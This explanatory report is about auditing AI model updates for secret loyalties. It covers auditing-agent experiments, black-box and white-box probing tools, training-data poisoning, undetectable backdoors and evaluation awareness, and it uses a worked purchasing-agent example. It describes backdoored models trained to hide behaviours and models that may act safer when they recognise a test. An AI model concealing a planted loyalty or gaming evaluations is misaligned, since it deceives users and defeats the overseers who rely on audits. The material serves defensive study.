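A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent that could repeat the exercise hundreds of times. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, labelled "Secret Loyalty", was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Other models flattered users, promoted themselves, opposed laws on AI or gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Further training made all 56 models less likely to admit their behaviour.

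The investigating agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the suspect model, write system prompts for it, and use one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it submitted ten guesses. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on each of the 56 models.

Three of the tools rely on a language model's ability to continue any text, not just answer questions. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and lets the model continue a fragment of raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A model trained to conceal something in ordinary chat may still reveal it when prompted in these ways.

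| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

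The helper model improved the audits because the agent rarely used the tools well without it. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose words the audited model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools made the audits worse. Models that the agent steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. When given Petri's summaries, the agent asked the suspect model only about a third as many questions of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to mean that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write programs that only appeared to solve impossible problems. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming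 contests, which pointed to this behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

White-box tools helped with some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were less strongly trained against admitting it, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent found one of these models' opposition to AI laws in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. For models more strongly trained against admitting their behaviour, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone.

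The models most relevant to a supplier update were the hardest to audit. They had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against admitting their hidden behaviour. The agent found that behaviour in 22.2% of audits of these models, averaged over all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor can't choose which kind of model to face, so good results on the easier groups are weak evidence that the same tools would work against someone competent at hiding a loyalty.

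The model that favoured Anthropic's staff is the closest parallel to a narrow loyalty. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent used user sampling with a helper, the model generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models trained less strongly against admitting it. An auditor could similarly ask the purchasing agent to write a customer's next order and check whether hospitals or Harbor come up too often. Suppliers of closed models often don't allow this kind of sampling, so the auditor may have to ask for it.

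AuditBench probably understates what a good audit could achieve, because its investigator was a small model and examined each suspect model without access to its predecessor. It may also overstate what an audit could achieve, because the researchers added each behaviour through narrow training, which leaves clear traces in the activations, and allowed a generous ten guesses per audit. An auditor who gave the office ten possible loyalties would be right more often than one who named a single loyalty, but would not be ten times as useful.

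### What auditors need to know about the principal

Lamerton and Roger asked how much an auditor must already know to find a secret loyalty. They used three versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician, but only if the user had expressed extreme views that could benefit that politician. In held-out conversations that met this condition, the models did so about 70% of the time. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants, and their predictions on everyday chats stayed very close to those of the original models. Comparing the models' ordinary answers with those of the originals would therefore probably have revealed little.

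The researchers gave auditors increasing amounts of information over four levels. At the first level, auditors knew only that a model can have a hidden aim, and at the second, that it can have a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew the condition that activated the loyalty, but not whom the model served. At the fourth, they knew whom it served but not the condition. For each level, the researchers wrote ten prompts for each of five black-box techniques, which included direct questions, prefilling and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected three answers to each prompt, or 30 for each combination of model, technique and level. An AI judge reviewed the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged by hand.

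At the first three levels, none of the techniques found the loyalty in any of the models. At the fourth, direct questions produced a telling answer 10% of the time for the smallest and largest models, 17% for the middle one, and 7% for a variant with a less selective loyalty. Prefilling produced no telling answers from the three main models, even at the fourth level.

These rates are rough because each comes from only 30 answers. Three telling answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 26%, and five with about 7% to 34%, so the difference between the models could easily be chance. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% for any one technique, although a rate that high is unlikely given zeros across all the techniques and three levels.

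Even at a rate of 10% per answer, an auditor who knew the principal and collected 30 answers would have a 96% chance of getting at least one that revealed the loyalty, if the answers were independent. The original, unaltered models never gave such an answer. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for when they checked the answers by hand. An auditor without that knowledge might not recognise the three or so answers that revealed the loyalty.

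Knowing whom the loyalty served helped auditors more than knowing when it activated. This helps the office, because anyone auditing its purchasing agent would suspect Harbor early on. It helps much less with a general chatbot, since many people and organisations could have had a motive to plant a loyalty.

**The name-swap check** tests whether a model favours one particular principal, as replacing Harbor with Calder does for the purchasing agent. Lamerton and Roger put other politicians' names into conversations that otherwise met the condition, and the models showed the behaviour in at most 1 of 100. They then ran a separate audit of the 7-billion-parameter model in which the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. The five techniques brought out the behaviour in 18% of answers about the right politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others.

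The swap matters because an ordinary model can also look loyal. When Petri was given full information, the unaltered smallest model produced loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its altered copy. Without a control, an auditor might have flagged the wrong model. However, the check works best as confirmation. When Petri was given the principal but not the condition, the loyalty seldom activated, so Petri found no meaningful difference between the names.

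The study tested only one kind of loyalty, in small models. The behaviour often failed to appear in Petri's conversations even when the auditor knew everything, so it probably occurred in fewer situations than a capable attacker would want. Lamerton and Roger also did not try white-box methods or compare the altered models with the originals, as a tester of updates would. They think white-box methods might do better, since simple readings of a model's activations have exposed some backdoored models in earlier work.

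### Inspecting the training data

An auditor with the training data can search it for the loyalty before examining the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several sets of training data for concern on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
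| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even the worst of these results would be useful, because a person could read three conversations in a few minutes and one real find would be enough to open an investigation. But the numbers are tiny, and the test measured how many flagged conversations were planted, not how many planted ones the model missed. A random 100 conversations from the first set would contain 12 or 13 planted ones on average, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half.

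Random sampling is unreliable when the planted share is very small. If one conversation in a thousand is planted, a random sample of 100 will contain a planted one less than 10% of the time, so the auditor has to scan the whole set by machine. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a simple backdoor. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a loyalty that generalises to new situations probably needs many more examples, which would make inspection more promising for loyalties than for simple backdoors. It is not known how many more are needed.

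Planted data can also look innocent. The same essay describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a model acquired a fondness for the United Kingdom from data with all open references to the country removed. An AI reviewer that knew exactly how the method worked could not stop the transfer, so inspecting the data can't replace testing the model. A model that names the UK as its favourite country is very different from one that pursues British interests and weighs the risk of discovery, but a transferred fondness might be enough to create a mild preference between two sellers of office paper.

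### Evaluation awareness

An agent may favour Harbor only when it takes an order to be real. Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying that it is one, and acting on that recognition.

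Researchers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it transcripts and asking which came from tests. Leading models do this much better than chance. Researchers can also look in the model's activations for a direction that separates tests from real use. To measure how often a model says it is being tested, they usually have another model search its reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the figure that suppliers typically report in system cards is the rate of such remarks. That rate is only a lower limit on recognition, because a model can recognize a test without saying so.

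*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews recent work and finds mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark answers. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more of the requests in a safety test. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models which had learned about evaluations during training may behave more safely on them without remarking on the test. If so, a reasoning record that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

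Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' internal sense of being tested and found that the size and direction of the resulting change in safety-related behaviour varied from model to model. An auditor therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's test score.

A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose the September agent wrongly chooses Harbor in 15% of real orders but never in an order it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share r of the test orders, the tester will measure

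measured rate = (1 − r) × true rate

With r at 80%, the measured rate is 3%, barely above the July version's 2%. A count of zero in 400 orders would normally limit the true rate to about 0.75%, but here the limit would be 3.75%. If the agent recognised every test, the count would provide no information about real orders. These are worst cases, because nobody knows r for a particular suite and an agent may be less consistent than this one.

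An update can also change r. According to the review, reinforcement learning tends to make models mention testing more often, and extending one such stage in the open model OLMo 3 roughly doubled these mentions. A new version might therefore favour Harbor less in a test only because it is better at recognising tests. The auditor should compare how readily the two versions recognise the suite as a test before comparing their choices.

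The office's best remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. Old orders with real prices and mistakes are more convincing than invented ones, and replaying them through the usual app is more convincing than using a mock shop. Auditors with access to the model's internals can also steer it away from the direction that represents testing and see whether its choices change. Most of this research concerns refusals and benchmark scores, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a preference for a seller. A narrow loyalty can also pass an audit even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

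### What the theory of undetectable backdoors assumes

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical audit. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

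"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about hiding a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The first applies to any classifier, but only if the auditor can query the model without seeing inside it. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, so finding a single input on which the altered and original models disagree would be about as hard as forging a signature. The second result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple training methods, one of which produces a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer here uses the prescribed method and the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

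Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve, which most cryptographers believe. The white-box result also assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training, so the proofs of training described earlier would need a small addition. The random seed would have to come from the auditor, or from several parties who don't all trust each other. If the supplier picks it, even a perfect record of the training run doesn't rule out the backdoor.

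Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that a supplier can hide a loyalty this way in a large language model, which has many layers and writes text. Their backdoor also exercises no judgement of its own, because somebody with the key has to alter the input each time. They thought that planting examples in the training data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. So the theory rules out a general guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor, but it doesn't show that audits of purchasing agents are futile.

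A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), favours the auditor. It considers backdoors whose trigger rule the model learns only from labels marking each training input as a trigger or not. If a model can learn the rule this way, so can somebody else. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct it. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

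However, the auditor must already have those examples, and an auditor who suspects nothing won't have collected any. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover rules that someone writes directly into the weights. The proof is most useful after an incident. If offices had already collected several hundred orders in which the agent overpaid Harbor and several hundred normal ones, an auditor could work out which customers the rule singled out.

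### The case for pessimism and the defenders' advantages

Banerjee and Aarne argue that current defences are inadequate. They group these defences into securing the computers on which a supplier builds its models, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring the model in use to block bad actions. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will fund the missing research. However, they expect ordinary evaluations to detect a broad ideological bias fairly easily. A broad bias towards Harbor might be just as easy to detect, provided somebody tests for it.

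*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* agrees that secret loyalties can already evade black-box audits, but calls the problem tractable because every loyalty has a particular beneficiary. In his own later essay, Banerjee develops this point into five advantages that defenders have over secret loyalties compared with misalignment that nobody intended:

- Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since it is only possible that such traces exist. AuditBench gives further reason for caution, because the tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way.
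- An attacker will probably instruct an AI research assistant in plain language, so a supplier can monitor what its staff ask for. This depends on a guess about how future attackers will work, and only the supplier can do it.
- One attacker is unlikely to reach several suppliers, so models from different companies can check each other. An office could have a rival's model review each purchase. Banerjee expects this to become less useful if one company pulls far ahead, which he thinks more likely than not.
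- Once investigators trace a loyalty to a person, that person can be dismissed or prosecuted. A foreign government is harder to stop.
- There are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 that deserve high priority, and 500 to 2,000 if one includes every technical insider with access to training.

The last advantage is the strongest for testing, but even a short list can require many conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying each principal with each plausible condition, and they used about 20 conversations for a single combination. With 40 conditions, 25 principals would take 20,000 conversations and 2,000 principals would take 1.6 million, and the auditor must still have thought of the right condition. Banerjee also had coups and governments in mind, so his list would not include Harbor, but an auditor who has built a loyalty test suite will already have a list of the supplier's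 interests.

The two assessments are compatible. Banerjee claims that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than unintended misalignment, not that defending against them is easy, and he is not confident that leading companies have the necessary logging and security. The experiments so far support pessimism about black-box audits by people who don't know whom to suspect, and somewhat more optimism about audits by people who have the weights, the training data and a short list of suspects.

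### What each level of access could detect

The table assumes a competent auditor who can compare the old and new versions. The column on accidental changes is the best supported. The other two are partly extrapolated from small models and planted behaviours.

| Access | Accidental change | Secret loyalty that activates widely | Secret loyalty with a narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Likely to be found if it exceeds the suite's minimum detectable drift | Possible if the auditor tests the right principal and the agent doesn't recognise the tests | Unlikely unless a test happens to include the trigger |
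| Token probabilities as well | Can reveal a preference too weak to change the answers | May reveal a raised probability for the principal's name | Little to see on ordinary text, unless the training left traces |
| Weights and activations | Can reveal a change that doesn't yet affect behaviour | May reveal features connected with the principal, which steering can test | Sometimes found in experiments, but without any guarantee |
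| Training data and records | Often the best evidence of the cause | May reveal planted examples or a missing approval, unless the data look innocent or somebody altered the records | The same, but a small sample can easily miss a few planted examples |

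## Deciding whether to accept the update

The office with the purchasing agent has the supplier's changelog and can question both versions, but it can't inspect the weights or the training data. It has to decide before the July version disappears on December 14, and it will probably still be unsure by then whether the agent has a hidden loyalty. It can still make a sensible decision if it decides beforehand which results would lead it to accept the update, restrict it, wait or refuse.

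### "Test Before You Deploy"

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose such a procedure for companies that build software on a hosted model. The customer first writes a "production contract", a list of things the model must do, each with a measurable threshold. The customer then sorts its test prompts into categories by risk and scores each category separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the thresholds and blocks the update for review if any category falls short.

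Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, all its output in JSON (a strict format for passing data between programs) must be valid, and its code must have no security violations. If the assistant fails, the customer can reword the prompts, change the workflow around the model or fall back on another model, then test again.

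Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Authentication and SQL database functions stayed stable, but structured output varied a good deal. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A single average over all 25 prompts could have hidden these failures.

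Sonnet 4 wrote a function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Chance could also explain the failure, because identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, and a handful of runs can't show which explanation is right. The researchers used the web interface, which doesn't show fixed version identifiers. They call the trial exploratory and admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. They did not test whose interests a model serves, but an office could add that as a test category and calculate a threshold for it.

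### Choosing a threshold

An office should set its threshold before seeing the results, based on the largest change it would tolerate. If it waits, it will be tempted to pick a threshold that the update passes, especially if the staff already like the new version. Suppose the office would accept a rise of up to 3 percentage points in how often the agent buys from Harbor when a rival has the better offer. The update passes if the whole 90% interval for the measured rise is below 3 points, and fails if the whole interval is above. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the office needs data from more orders.

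The number of orders determines how often the test gives a clear answer. If the July version makes this mistake 2% of the time and the office replays 200 orders, the interval for an unchanged version extends about 2.3 points on either side of the result. An update that changed nothing would pass only about 69% of the time. With 400 orders, it would pass about 92% of the time. A small office may have to choose a looser threshold or accept more undecided results, and it should decide which before running the test.

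A rate is the wrong measure for some events. If the agent sends the office's card number to an unknown address even once, the office should stop and find out why.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept | All changes are within tolerance and agree with the changelog |
| Accept with fewer permissions | A change is too large, but approvals, a spending cap or a blocked tool would limit the harm |
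| Hold | A result is undecided or unexplained, and the old version is still available and safe |
| Refuse | No restriction would limit the harm enough, or the supplier has made a false statement about its own interests |

### The office's decision

The office replays 200 old orders in which a rival had the better offer. The July version wrongly chooses Harbor in 4 of them and the September version in 28. The rise is 12 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 8 to 16, so the update fails. When Calder's name replaces Harbor's, the July version makes the mistake 4 times and the September version 5 times. The supplier's changelog reported this side effect as a rise of 13 points, which is consistent with the office's result.

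The office can't use the replay to confirm the promised drop in late deliveries, because nobody knows when the sellers it didn't use would have delivered. It can use the replay to test shortlists, which the supplier listed as untested. The office asks both versions for a shortlist in 100 cases where a rival has the best offer. The July version omits that offer 3 times and the September version omits it 16 times. When Calder replaces Harbor, the September version omits it 4 times.

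The changelog doesn't explain this difference, so the office investigates before drawing a conclusion. It reruns both versions on the same day, in case the search tool has changed, and checks the model name and settings on every response. It then repeats the test with new requests. If the difference remains, it sends the results to the supplier and asks for the cause. The supplier may answer that the training that produced the bias in orders also affected the shortlists. This is plausible, but only someone with the training records could confirm it.

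The bias seems to cost the office little. If a rival beats Harbor in 20 of the office's 50 monthly orders, a rise of 12 points means between two and three more bad purchases a month. At $3 each, these would cost about $7. Based on the supplier's figures, the office would probably also have two fewer late deliveries a month, and many offices would accept that trade. But the supplier tested no orders above $500, where the same bias could cost much more.

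In the changelog, the supplier suggests that users require approval for every Harbor order. This protects the office only if the person who approves the order can see the better offer, and the September version often leaves that offer off the shortlist. The office therefore keeps the July version and asks the supplier for a corrected update. If none arrives by December 14, the office will accept the September version with fewer permissions. The agent may then draft orders but not pay for them, and a clerk will check the price of anything above $100 at two other sellers. If the shortlists had been sound, the office could have accepted the update at once with the approval rule.

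### What a passed audit is worth

The supplier did not hide the bias in orders. For a loyalty that somebody did hide, the office may have nothing but an auditor's report that the update passed. How much a pass should reassure it depends on three numbers: the chance p of a hidden loyalty before the audit, the share d of such loyalties that the audit detects, and the share f of clean updates that set off a false alarm. By Bayes' rule,

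chance of a loyalty after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

chance of a loyalty after an alarm = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

In an example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 updates contain a hidden loyalty (p = 1%), and an audit has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Audit detects 30% | Audit detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal updates that pass | 70 | 10 |
| Clean updates that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
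| **Chance of a loyalty after a pass** | **0.7%** | **0.1%** |
| Loyal updates that cause an alarm | 30 | 90 |
| Clean updates that cause an alarm | 495 | 495 |
| **Chance of a loyalty after an alarm** | **6%** | **15%** |

A pass from the weaker audit lowers the chance of a hidden loyalty only from 1% to 0.7%, while a pass from the stronger one lowers it to about 0.1%. A report that an update "passed" therefore means little without an estimate of the share of loyalties the audit would have caught. In experiments so far, that share ranged from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the tools and what the auditor already knew. An auditor could estimate its own detection rate by having colleagues plant loyalties in copies of the model and seeing how many it finds, though the estimate would apply only to loyalties similar to the planted ones.

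After an alarm from the stronger audit, the update is still probably clean, with a 15% chance of containing a loyalty. The alarm is a reason to hold the update and look further. If a second audit with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a loyalty rises to about 77%, assuming the two audits make their mistakes independently. Running the same probes again may break that assumption, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time could cause another.

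The result also depends on the starting estimate, and nobody knows the right one. If the office thinks a loyalty is more likely because its supplier owns a seller, it might start from 10%. The chance of a loyalty would then be 7.6% after a pass from the weaker audit and 1.2% after a pass from the stronger one.

Whether 0.7% is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. If a hidden loyalty could cost the office $500, the expected loss is under $4. If it could cost $500,000, the expected loss is about $3,700, and the office would do well to lower the agent's spending limit even if the update passes the audit, since a lower limit reduces the loss however good the audit was.

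### Urgent security fixes

Suppose the September update also fixes a vulnerability that lets a seller's web page trick the agent into sending out card details. If the office stays with the July version to avoid the bias, it remains vulnerable. It should first ask the supplier for the fix alone. The supplier can usually provide this if the fix is in a tool, a filter or the system prompt. If the fix came from retraining the weights, the same training may also have produced the bias, and the supplier may not be able to separate the two quickly.

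In that case the office has to compare the two risks. An attacker could spend up to the card's limit, whereas the bias costs a few dollars an order. The office could keep the July version without giving it access to the card, or take the September version and approve every purchase. Either way, the office can finish its tests after the immediate danger has passed.

A supplier could also call an update urgent to rush users into accepting it, and an insider might use an emergency release to plant a loyalty in the agent because fewer people would check it. The supplier should therefore name the component that contains the fix and give auditors details of the security flaw in confidence. The office can still run a small part of its suite within an hour, such as 50 Harbor orders with their Calder controls. This would probably detect a rise in the rate from 2% to 15%, but it might miss a smaller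 change.

### When the old version disappears

ChatGPT users have had little time to refuse some updates. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. On March 11 it removed the GPT-5.1 models, and conversations that had used them continued automatically on newer ones. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which replaced GPT-5.1 Thinking, had been out for six days. Users could complain or leave, but they couldn't keep GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT.

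Other retirements came with more notice. In May, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. The February and May retirements did not affect the programming interface, so developers could keep using those models for a while.

Besides saving the old version's answers, the office can prepare for a withdrawal by trying out a second supplier before it needs one. It should also keep its own copy of the order history and the agent's memory, because refusing an update is harder if leaving the supplier means losing both. It could ask for a contract with a notice period longer than its tests take.

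### When there is no way back

Some suppliers switch everyone to a new version at once and offer users no way to return, though the supplier can still reverse the update. OpenAI did this twice in 2025 with updates that users could not reverse themselves. It rolled back GPT-4o in April, and in June it rolled back a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier, after its monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

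Restoring the old model may not restore the agent's old behavior either. If the September version spends a month noting in its memory that Harbor is reliable and other sellers are slow, the July version will read the same notes after a rollback. The office should copy the memory before the update and restore that copy along with the model. Restoring both won't undo orders the agent has already placed or messages it has sent.

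If both versions are available, the office can let the new one propose orders for a few weeks while the old one places them. If the supplier has already switched, the safest course is to treat the agent as new. The office withdraws the agent's permission to pay, reviews every order at first and restores the permissions as good results accumulate.

### Who could do the checking

A single office knows its own orders best, and a supplier would find it hard to train a model to pass tests made from them. But few offices have the time to replay 200 orders for every update, and 200 orders are too few to detect a small bias.

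A shared testing body, such as a trade association or consumer group, could pool the work. If 100 offices each contributed 20 orders, the interval for an unchanged version would shrink from 2.3 points on either side to about 0.7. Members' fees could pay for the tests, so the body wouldn't depend on the supplier. The body might also notice that one member's agent behaves unlike everyone else's, which no office could discover alone. It would still have only the access any customer has, unless suppliers gave it more.

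An auditor hired by the supplier can see the weights and training records, but has a reason to keep its client happy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and the evaluators they work with, and possible conflicts of interest. Independence rules can reduce the problem, but the supplier usually still chooses the auditor.

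Embedded evaluators work inside the company, ideally with the access of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model's training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to staff. Of the four, they are best placed to find out why an agent favours Harbor and whether anyone intended it, but they also depend most on the company's cooperation.

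### Audit laws in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

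The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk. The law uses the same thresholds for that risk as California's SB 53, and a preference for Harbor would fall far below them. One part of the audit is relevant to secret loyalties, because a developer's safety framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff. An auditor could discover that an employee might have tampered with a model, but never test whom the model favours. An annual audit would also come too late for most updates.

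California's new law regulates AI auditors but does not itself require audits. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may examine the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. They can't audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. Reasonable pay from the developer does not count as a conflict of interest. The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, a rule that would also suit voluntary audits of loyalty. The companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. Neither law makes loyalty a subject of an audit or calls for an audit of each update.

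### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

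Anthropic went further with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six members and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can still demand narrowly defined redactions. Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* reports that METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need the company's permission to publish.

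These terms followed difficult negotiations. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

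OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

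The projects are also short or narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

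| Arrangement | Would it examine loyalty? | Would it examine each update? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Only as part of catastrophic risk | No, the audit is annual |
| California AB 1405 | No, it sets rules for auditors | No |
| METR at Anthropic | It could, but the announced focus is risk and safety practices | Anthropic has not promised this |
| OpenAI's four projects | Partly, through tests for deception and covert behaviour | No, they cover limited periods or selected models |

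Apollo Research comes closest to looking for a secret loyalty. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a test might expose a loyalty planted by a rogue employee or an intruder. But if the supplier's management had wanted the purchasing agent to favour Harbor, the agent would be doing what its developer intended, and an evaluator with this brief would have no reason to report it.
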